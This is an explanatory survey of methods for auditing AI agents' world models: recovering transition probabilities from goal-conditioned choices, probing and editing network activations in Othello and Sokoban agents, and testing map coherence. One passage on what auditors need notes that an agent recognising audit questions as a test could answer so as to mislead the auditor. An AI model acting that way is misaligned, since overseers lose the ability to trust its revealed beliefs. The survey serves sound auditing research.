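Most agents have no separate world model for an auditor to inspect, and a company that sells access to an agent may not let outsiders see inside the agent's network. The auditor can still watch what the agent does. Bellot and colleagues showed how little watching alone can reveal, but an auditor who also chooses the agent's goals can learn much more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, an auditor can work out the environment's transition probabilities from its choices, and they gave a procedure for doing so.

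### An older theorem that promised too much

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to show that the simplest and most successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They proved only that such a regulator responds to each state of the system with one fixed action, and they counted this list of responses as the model. The list can prescribe the same action in every state, and then it contains no information about the system. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that their paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any maths paper he had seen. His Gooder Regulator Theorem, which Ruthenis relied on, repairs the result.

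*Math for AI safety* (2026) uses a thermostat to explain what would count as better evidence. A thermostat keeps a room at the set temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. A device that kept the temperature steady however someone rewired the heating would need a model of which mechanism does what. The newer theorems are therefore about agents that succeed at many different goals, or in many altered environments.

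### Goals, depth and failure rates

Richens and colleagues model the environment as a *controlled Markov process*. It has a finite number of states, a finite number of actions (at least two), fixed transition probabilities, and no built-in reward. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other.

The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Several of these goals in a fixed order make a sequence, and the number of sub-goals is its *depth*, n. A *composite goal* gives the agent several sequences and is met by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in ten steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A sensible robot compares its chances of completing the repair with its chances of finding an engineer, so its choice is evidence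 of what it expects.

The theorem assumes that the agent is competent, but nothing about how it works inside. The measure of competence is a *failure rate*, δ. For every composite goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. A perfect agent has δ = 0, and an agent with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as a perfect one.

### Reading a probability from a switch

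Suppose a robot faces a sticking door that opens on 30% of pushes, and an auditor wants to recover that number from the robot's choices. The auditor gives the robot an either-or goal about ten pushes:

- Low branch: step left first, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- High branch: step right first, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot has unlimited time to return to the closed door between pushes, so its success depends only on how often the door opens. Its first action commits it to a branch, and a competent robot picks the more likely one. The auditor repeats the question with increasing values of k and notes where the robot switches branches.

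| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | High |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | High |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | High |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Low |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Low |

The robot switches at k = 3, so the auditor estimates the probability as 3/10. Any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35 would have produced the same switch, and a goal with more pushes would narrow the range. The auditor needs to see only the robot's first step, so the robot never has to push the door. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition model.

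Each push adds two sub-goals, one for reaching and pushing the door, and another for the result. The opening step adds one more, so a goal with 10 pushes has depth 21.

### How accurate the estimate is

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of a true transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.10 at depth 51 (25 pushes) and at most 0.05 at depth 201. Halving the error takes about four times the depth.

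The agent can perform quite badly and still yield a good estimate. With a failure rate of 0.9, the maximum error at depth 201 rises from 0.05 to 0.16, but goals of depth 2,001 bring it back down to 0.05. Unless k is close to the switching point, the worse branch is almost certain to fail over a long series of pushes, so even an agent held to a low standard has to choose the better one.

This remedy works only if the agent keeps to its failure rate on the longer goals too. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that any imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone will eventually exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 as goals get longer.

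The bound is least useful for rare events. Suppose a clean-up command erases customer data once in every hundred runs. At depth 51, the error can be about 0.02, twice the true probability. A perfect agent would bet on no erasures in 25 runs, which has a 78% chance, and the auditor would estimate the probability of erasure as zero. The agent would make the same bet for any probability below about 2.7%. To distinguish one in a hundred from never, the auditor needs goals with 69 runs. For a one-in-ten-thousand event, the auditor needs about 6,900 runs, or a depth of nearly 14,000.

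Beyond the difficulty of measurement, Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with a limited horizon need not learn low-probability transitions at all. It could be excellent at goals of ordinary length and not know that a particular command is dangerous. Most catastrophes that auditors worry about are rare events of this kind, so competence on everyday tasks is little evidence that an agent understands them.

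The procedure recovers probabilities of 0 and 1 exactly. If the door never opens, for example, no agent with a failure rate below 1 will bet that it does.

### Agents that care only about the next step

Behaviour reveals nothing about transition probabilities if the agent is *myopic*, meaning that all its goals must be achieved immediately after its first action. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce the result. Any choices it makes would also be optimal in a world where every action has identical effects, and in that world a particular result could have any probability from 0 to 1. Richens and colleagues conclude that no procedure can use the agent's policy to put any limits on the probabilities.

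A myopic agent may still contain a detailed world model, but an auditor would have to look for it inside the network.

### A test in a small random world

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned a transition model from 500 to 10,000 random steps, then planned with it. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience. They queried the agents with a simpler version of the procedure, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures, and measured the average error against the true probabilities.

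| Goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the bound guarantees nothing. The procedure still worked, and agents that could handle deeper goals with little average loss yielded more accurate models.

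However, deeper questions soon stopped helping. With 100 combinations of state and action, 2,000 random steps give the agent about 20 tries at each. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 will be off by about 0.07 on average after 20 tries, and by about 0.03 after 100. These are almost exactly the errors that remained, so the procedure seems to have recovered the agents' own models, including their mistakes.

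That is encouraging for an auditor, but these agents were unusually easy subjects because they had explicit world models and chose the best branch according to them. The experiment doesn't show how well the method works on an agent that plans badly or that never learned an explicit model.

### The true environment or the agent's beliefs

The theorem recovers the environment's true dynamics because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the true environment. This makes it less useful to an auditor looking for false beliefs. If the agent meets the assumption, its choices match reality to within the theorem's bound, so there are no large errors to find, and an agent with badly mistaken beliefs probably doesn't meet the assumption.

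For this purpose, Richens and colleagues modify their assumption to say that the agent has its own world model, M, and that its choices would succeed nearly as often as possible if M were true. The same queries then recover M, with the same error bound.

Suppose the robot at the sticking door doesn't switch until k = 7. It has passed up a 99% chance of success at k = 6 to bet on more than six openings, which has about a 1% chance of happening. The robot is not competent at this goal in the real world. Under the modified assumption, it believes that the door opens about 70% of the time.

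The auditor can't tell from the choices whether the modified assumption is true. The robot might know that the door opens on 30% of pushes but be very bad at working out the odds for ten pushes. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does poorly at a set of goals, someone can always construct a different world in which the same behaviour would look competent. That world need not match either reality or what the agent believes.

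An auditor could look for signs of a single underlying belief by asking about the same door in several ways, with different numbers of pushes, and checking that the estimates agree. The robot should also switch only once as k rises, apart from some wavering near the switching point. An agent that was merely bad at planning would probably give inconsistent estimates, though one that made a systematic arithmetic error could still pass these checks.

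Lu and colleagues' solution is to certify transitions one at a time. Their method checks whether the true probability falls within the range implied by the agent's choices, so the auditor has to know that probability or have a good estimate of it. For certified transitions at n = 100, the method reduces the maximum error from 5.31 percentage points to 0.67. In a maze with 625 positions, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when the researchers placed both at certified transitions. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones, the agent often got stuck in loops. Lu and colleagues do not say whether bad planning or a bad model is to blame at the uncertified transitions.

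### Savage's theorem

Inferring beliefs from choices is an old idea in decision theory, best known from Leonard Savage's 1954 representation theorem. Savage proved that anyone who can rank every available act, and whose rankings obey certain axioms of rationality, chooses as if maximising expected utility under one particular set of probabilities. One axiom, for instance, rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Comparisons between bets reveal the person's probabilities. Someone who would rather win £100 if it rains than £100 if a fair coin lands heads must consider rain more than 50% likely. The either-or goals use the same principle.

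Richens and colleagues argue that their modified theorem assumes much less about the agent than Savage's does. It uses only the agent's top choice for each goal, whereas Savage's requires a complete ranking of acts. It also allows choices that fit the agent's beliefs imperfectly, which Savage's axioms rule out and which matters because most current AI systems break those axioms. However, Savage's theorem recovers the person's preferences as well as their beliefs, while the newer procedure must be given the agent's goal.

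A representation theorem doesn't show whether the agent has learned anything true. Richens and colleagues note that it may be possible to assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. The original theorem avoids this problem by requiring the agent to succeed at many goals in the real environment, which it can't do without information about how that environment works.

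### Changing the environment instead of the goal

An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), recovers more than transition probabilities. It concerns an agent that keeps the same known goal while someone alters its environment and tells it what has changed. If the agent still chooses almost as well as possible under a large enough set of changes, its choices determine an approximate causal model, which specifies which variables influence which others and how strongly. When the agent falls only slightly short of the best possible performance, the error in this model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

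Their procedure also looks for the point where the agent's decision switches, by applying a change with some probability and adjusting that probability. The same idea would distinguish the two world models that Bellot and colleagues' medical AI might hold. The auditor tells the AI, which normally prescribes treatment B, that some fraction of patients now take the second drug, and gradually raises that fraction. If the AI expects B to be better for those patients too, it never switches. If it expects A to be better for them, it switches to A once they make up a third of all patients, because B's 40-point disadvantage among them then cancels its 20-point advantage among everyone else.

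A recovered transition model would not have answered this question. Richens and colleagues explain that an agent can be perfect at every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. It needs that knowledge only when someone interferes with one of them. The causal theorem, however, covers only decisions that don't affect the outcome by changing the environment, such as classifying an image. This excludes most tasks that involve acting over many steps.

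### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

Randomising makes the estimate worse. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the branches succeeds at least half as often as a perfect agent, but its choices reveal nothing. The extended theorem therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5, and its bound is looser. For a true probability of 0.5 and 25 trials, the maximum error rises from 0.10 to 0.18 for a perfect agent, and from 0.13 to 0.28 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.4. The auditor must also find out how often the agent takes each opening step, which may mean asking every question many times.

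The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. This is because the goals refer to the true states and there is no deadline. The agent can wander at random until it reaches the door and pushes it, and it may complete the goal without noticing. Only the opening step requires an intelligent decision, for which the agent has to know the odds. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if time mattered. It can certainly fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes, because when everything looks the same, an agent can be optimal at such goals without knowing any transition probabilities.

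The clearest gain is that the goals are simpler. Written in formal logic, the original goal for 25 pushes has to list every possible order of successes and failures, over 33 million sequences. Cifuentes's version offers only two sequences, a run of successes or a run of failures. If the robot prefers aiming for three failures in a row over one success, but prefers aiming for one success over four failures in a row, the door must open between about 28% and 32% of the time. These two comparisons involve at most four pushes and give a narrower range than the ten-push goal did. Richens and colleagues used similar goals in their experiment but had a weaker guarantee for them. Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, faster than the original bound.

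### What an auditor would need

The auditor must be able to give the agent any goal the procedure calls for. A language model can at least accept such goals in plain English, though it may not pursue them competently. The procedure also takes many questions, even in the 20-state test environment, which has 2,000 transition probabilities. With 25 trials, an efficient search for the switch takes about five questions per probability, or about 10,000 in total. A company's computer network is far more complex, so it is more realistic to test only the few transitions a task depends on, such as logging in or submitting an order.

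The agent must also pursue the goals sincerely. To test how likely the agent thinks a command is to erase customer data, the auditor has to give it a goal with one branch that counts erasure as success. A well-behaved agent will avoid that branch whatever it believes, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that it considers erasure unlikely. An agent that recognises the questions as a test could also choose its answers to mislead the auditor. Swapping the opening steps between the branches would expose a dislike of stepping left, but it wouldn't expose either of these problems.

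Bellot and colleagues measure how much uncertainty about the agent's real goal limits what an observer can infer. They consider how much better the medical AI expects treatment B to be than A for patients on the second drug, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the AI pursues exactly the outcome its overseers record, its past behaviour implies that this value is at least −0.4. If it pursues its own notion of health, which matches the record in at least 90% of the cases the overseers count as healthy, the lower bound drops to −0.64. If nobody knows how the two are related, the bound is −1, the lowest possible value, so it rules nothing out.

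For many audits, the hardest requirement to meet is a complete list of states. The auditor can only ask about states on the list, so the procedure can't discover that the agent divides up the world differently. The procedure also recovers only the transition model, not the agent's beliefs about the present state. An auditor therefore can't use the original theorem or its extension to hidden states to find out whether the agent believes a network is real or a mock-up.

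The method's main advantage is that it needs no access to the agent's activations, unlike probes, which are trained on them. But an agent that plans poorly may know things that don't show in its behaviour, and a probe might still find them. Richens and colleagues also stress that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Using the agent's own estimates of value

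An auditor with a little more access may need far fewer goals. Many game-playing and robotic agents compute *Q-values*, which predict the total future reward from taking each action in each state. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) introduced P-learning, which searches for the transition model under which each Q-value matches the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

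Each goal the agent has trained on adds a constraint on what its world model could be. In a finite environment where actions have deterministic outcomes, one goal is almost always enough to identify the model. Where outcomes are random, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states. With fewer goals, several models may fit, and the one that P-learning returns depends partly on its starting guess. Letcher and colleagues describe each model that fits as a possible subjective belief of the agent. The same ambiguity allows a value-equivalent model to leave out a broken vase.

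Letcher and colleagues recovered an accurate world model from an agent trained on only four goals, each of which was to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to a given position. The agent's Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. They then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model, and these were nearly optimal at reaching a target joint speed, although none of the original goals had involved speed. An auditor who looks only at an agent's training goals may therefore underestimate what its knowledge could be used for.

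In another test, one agent learned to drive a car to certain positions on a hill and another learned to reach certain speeds. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. The agents may have shared false beliefs, or P-learning may have introduced the same errors into both models, and the comparison can't distinguish these explanations. The method also doesn't cover agents that see only part of their environment or that learn no Q-values, which excludes most agents built on language models.

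## Finding boards, maps and plans inside trained networks

An auditor who can record an agent's activations can use a probe to look for a world model in them, rather than inferring everything from the agent's behaviour. Training may have produced such a model even if nobody designed the network to contain one. Researchers developed much of this method on board games and puzzles, where a short program can compute the true state at every moment.

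### How probing works

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the network that controls a robot represents whether a certain door is open. The auditor runs the robot through many situations, noting the door's state each time and recording the activations at one layer of the network. Each recording is a list of numbers, h, with the label "open" or "closed". The auditor then fits the probe

p(open) = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

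Here w contains one weight for each activation, w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, b is a constant, and the sigmoid turns the total into a probability. Fitting means choosing w and b so that the correct labels get high probabilities. The network doesn't change. For example, with two activations, h = (2, −1), and a fitted probe with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total is 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into an 82% probability that the door is open.

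This probe is *linear* because it only adds up weighted activations. A *nonlinear* probe is a small neural network, which can pick up more complicated patterns.

A probe with thousands of weights could memorise its training examples, so the auditor tests it on new ones. These should come from different runs than the training examples, since consecutive moments in one run are almost identical.

If a probe does well on new examples, the information is in the activations, but the network may only have passed it on from its input. To check this, the auditor trains the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a similar comparison in its definition, which counts a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could read it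 straight from the input. For example, counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear model of which capital belongs to which country.

The probe might also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, and the probe is trained to predict the labels. A probe that does this well must be memorising, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence of what the network represents.

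A network can also compute a fact and then make no use of it. The fact might be a by-product of some other calculation, or information for a decision that never comes up. To find out, the auditor intervenes along the probe's direction:

h′ = h + αw

A positive α shifts the probe's output towards "open", and a negative α shifts it towards "closed". If the robot then heads for a closed door as though it were open, the network was using the information about the door. Almost any large disturbance changes behaviour somehow, so the auditor should also try random directions of the same size.

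A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the network may not use the information, or it may have a second copy that the edit didn't touch.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known use of this method began with the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can affect discs on the far side of the board, so reconstructing the board from a list of moves takes work.

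Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue transcripts of 20 million Othello games played with random legal moves. Each transcript was only a list of squares, such as C4. The network was not given the board, the rules, or the fact that the squares formed a grid. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

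The model hadn't memorised the games. Othello has four possible first moves. When the researchers removed every game that began with one particular move from the training data, the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The error rates at the best layer were:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
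| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The results for the untrained network show why the comparison is necessary. A probe needs very little information to classify about three-quarters of the squares correctly. A square is occupied if its name has appeared in the transcript, and even a random network preserves that information. Slightly more than half the squares are occupied on average, so a probe that identifies them and guesses their colours will be wrong about 26% of the time. The linear probe on the trained network did only a little better than this, while the nonlinear probe recovered nearly the whole board.

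To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one disc changed. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed as errors. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the intervention and 0.12 after it.

They repeated the test on boards that no legal game can reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is especially strong evidence because no training transcript could have led to such a board.

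Editing a single layer often wasn't enough because later layers tended to restore the original disc, so the researchers had to edit each layer from the middle of the network onwards. An auditor who edited only one layer might have wrongly concluded that the network didn't use the board.

The same technique can show which beliefs a choice depends on. Li and colleagues edited the squares one at a time and measured how much each edit changed the probability of a given move. In the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. A second network, trained on championship games, also relied on many other squares, presumably because strong players choose moves for strategic reasons.

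### Asking in the wrong vocabulary

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled, not because the network stored the board in a complicated form. Replacing "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move, raised the best linear probe's accuracy from 75.0% to 99.6%. As Nanda explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the network predicts both players' moves, so this coding suits its task better.

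The original labels failed because a linear probe cannot reliably compute a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black whenever m × t = +1. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of m and t, and no such sum separates the black discs from the white ones.

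With the right labels, the intervention also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction made the network predict moves as if a disc had never been there, and cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

An auditor can therefore miss a belief by probing for it with the wrong labels. An auditor using only linear probes and the labels "black" and "white" would have concluded that the Othello network barely tracked the discs' colours, when it tracked nearly all of them. Similarly, an agent that manages servers might represent "the machine I am logged into is the live one" but not "machine 7 is the live one". A nonlinear probe can sometimes find the belief despite the wrong labels, as it did in Othello, but it can also compute more of the answer itself, which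 makes control tests more important. After a poor result, an auditor should try other ways of describing the state before concluding that the belief is absent.

Later researchers tested whether the finding was limited to one small network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reported further evidence that they learn the board.

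### Plans in agents trained without a model

Othello-GPT predicts moves but has no goal. The closest equivalent for an agent comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent called a DRC, which learned Sokoban by trial and error. Unlike MuZero, it has no separate world model to search with. Its network keeps a set of activations for each square of the grid and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

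The researchers trained one probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would step onto it later and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. The labels depended on the agent's later moves, so the researchers had to run each episode to the end to get them. Each probe used only the 32 activations for its square and had 160 weights, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. Probes trained on the raw picture of the level did far worse.

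The predictions for all the squares usually combined into connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues could watch these plans develop before the agent moved. In some levels, the agent first planned a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When they made the agent wait five steps at the start, its plans grew steadily more accurate.

They then edited the plans. They built levels with a short solution and a long one, and shifted the activations towards the long one. When the choice was between two paths for the agent, the agent took the longer path in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of similar size had this effect about 30% of the time. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the edits succeeded 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

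Those levels were simple and made for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, instead used difficult levels from a standard collection and tried to change individual moves. Their probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They scored their probes by F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 100.

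| What the probe predicted | F1 | Edits that changed the move as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For the directions, the best-case measure counts an edit as successful if it could produce any of the alternative moves that don't lead to an obvious dead end. This is a fairer test because edits often failed when they would have made the agent push a box into a place where it would be stuck permanently.

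The probe often decoded the agent's own direction correctly, but editing what it had found rarely changed the move. Later work showed that this was partly because of how the edits were made, so it is weaker evidence that the agent hardly uses the information. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found individual groups of activations, which they call channels, that store the plan directly. Editing the channels for the agent's movement changed the move 53% of the time, far more often than the probe-based edits did. They explain that these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and their test also included moves when it was.

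The decoded plans also explained why the agent sometimes walked in a circle before touching any box, even though every step reduced its reward. It was using the extra time to plan, though someone watching only its moves might have thought it was lost. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's plan was worse than usual when it began to circle, and improved about 60% faster while it circled. When they gave the agent six steps to wait at the start, about three-quarters of the early circling disappeared.

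The two teams interpret the planning process differently. Bush and colleagues think the agent searches forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and evaluates routes as it goes. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each competing plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent uses rules of thumb to improve a single plan and doesn't compare complete alternatives. Both teams agree that the plan exists and affects what the agent does.

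The 2025 study also examined how the network builds the plan. Some of its weights extend a planned route by one square in the direction of each move, so they encode how a push changes a box's position. Negative activations at walls stop the route from passing through them. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model. The agent was never trained to predict its surroundings, but it had to learn some of their dynamics to choose good moves.

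The researchers used this understanding to get the agent to solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 levels. The agent's plans faded over long distances, so they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, which kept longer plans stable.

The Sokoban network is unusually easy to audit. It has only 1.29 million parameters and, unlike a large language model, it has separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers knew where to look for each part of the plan.

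### Good directions from a bad map

A network can represent the present state accurately and still lack a sound model of its world, as Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers to give turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. The training data contained only each journey's start and destination and a list of directions such as "east" and "north".

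The networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and linear probes identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time. One network found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

Legal move predictions are weaker evidence of an internal board than they seem. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players drop discs until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a one-in-seven chance ignores the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. A tester has to look many moves ahead to detect that the program isn't tracking the board.

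They therefore devised two tests. The first checks whether the network *merges* histories that lead to the same state. Suppose two taxis start at the same corner with the same destination. One goes east and then north, the other north and then east, and they reach the same intersection. The same streets are open to both, so the network should allow the same onward routes. If it allows "east, east" after only one of these histories, it is treating one intersection as two places, and the pair scores zero. A turn counts as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%.

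The second test checks whether the network distinguishes different states. For any two taxis at different intersections, some sequence of turns is legal for one but not the other. Precision is the share of the differences the network draws that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that it finds.

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Merging | Distinguishing: precision | Distinguishing: recall |
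|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random routes | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

A probe can succeed where the merging test fails because it only requires the taxi's location to be encoded somewhere in the activations. The network's predictions may also depend on information left over from the route the taxi took to get there.

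The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. Even the map from the network trained on random routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because a map reconstructed from the true map's directions, with random errors added at the same rate, looked much more like Manhattan.

These faults mattered when the driver had to leave the planned route. For the network trained on shortest routes, replacing 1% of turns with a random legal turn reduced the share of valid journeys from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The network trained on random routes still completed 97% of journeys when half the turns were replaced.

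Vafa and colleagues also tested the two original Othello networks. The network trained on random games did well on both merging and distinguishing, and played almost perfectly after forced changes of move, while the one trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as a move was changed. In both Othello and Manhattan, networks trained on varied, aimless behaviour learned a more coherent model than those trained only on sensible choices. Most agents learn from purposeful behaviour, so the weaker results are more relevant to them.

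### Orbits without gravity

A network might have a good world model for its original task and still not use it for new ones. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with an *inductive bias probe*. The tester trains the network further on a few examples of a new task whose answers depend only on the state of the world, then checks how the network generalises. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read activations.

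Their main experiment was inspired by Kepler, who described how the planets move, and Newton, who explained that motion with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation it accounted for) above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions.

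Under Newton's law, the force between two masses m₁ and m₂ is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them. The network's answers fitted a different, meaningless formula in each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the transformer. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's mass, so a record of positions contains little information about that mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. But this can't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which is easy to work out from the positions.

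The Othello results are more puzzling, because researchers had already used probes and interventions to find a board inside networks trained on the game. Vafa and colleagues gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks to predict the labels from small sets of examples. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for two games that had reached the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer previously trained on Othello scored 0.703 and one starting from scratch scored 0.708. The Othello-trained transformer was worse at giving different answers for different positions, scoring 0.624 against 0.843.

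They suggest that the networks group together boards with the same legal moves, because that is all their original training required. When they trained one kind of network to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong, but the board it drew still had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. It had recovered "enough of" the board for its task. A value-equivalent model can leave out a broken vase for the same reason.

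### Is it a model or a collection of rules?

Defenders of the interpretability results can reply that poor behaviour doesn't prove the knowledge is missing. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* (2025) argues that anyone who claims a network lacks a robust world model should either examine its internals or explain why their tests bring out everything it can do. It proposes combining behavioural tests with *elicitation*, trying to get a model to show its full ability.

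In the taxi experiment, a network trained on shortest routes learns to give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. The distinguishing test counts that turn as impossible in the network's map, though the low probability may only mark it as a bad choice. Some of the low scores could therefore reflect a learned preference for short routes. The detour results are harder to explain this way, because the networks produced illegal turns after the detours.

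The inductive bias probe has a similar weakness. It tests which pattern a network picks up most easily during further training, which may not be the pattern it used before. Othello-GPT may represent the board and use it to choose moves, yet learn a shortcut when trained on a few examples of a new task. Vafa and colleagues say that the probe measures how a network learns, not what it represents. Knowing how a network learns may be more useful to an auditor who wants to know how an agent will handle new work.

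Good behaviour doesn't prove that a network has a world model, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define the term by what is inside the network. They point out that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. It would pass any behavioural test, but few people would say it had a model of the game.

Othello-GPT appears to work out the board by combining many local rules rather than by following a single procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron, discovered in earlier work, that follows a very local rule. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is useful but not always correct, so other parts of the network have to compensate when it is wrong.

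Singh and colleagues looked for these rules automatically. They described each neuron with a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. These trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well in the sixth of the network's eight layers. They then switched off the neurons that seemed to recognise one pattern that made a move legal. Excluding squares near the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of cases where a different pattern did.

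The difference between 7.7% and 0.8% shows that the neurons do roughly what their descriptions suggest. But the move usually remained a plausible choice, so other mechanisms must contribute. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* proposes one, in which the network copies the colours of discs from earlier moves. The paper also tries to explain how neurons compute which discs to flip, but does not succeed, and describes this failure as "mild evidence against" the idea that individual neurons follow readable rules.

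Nanda and colleagues found that from about the midpoint of the game onwards, the network sometimes identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board appeared. It may not need the board late in the game, since simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler rules at once.

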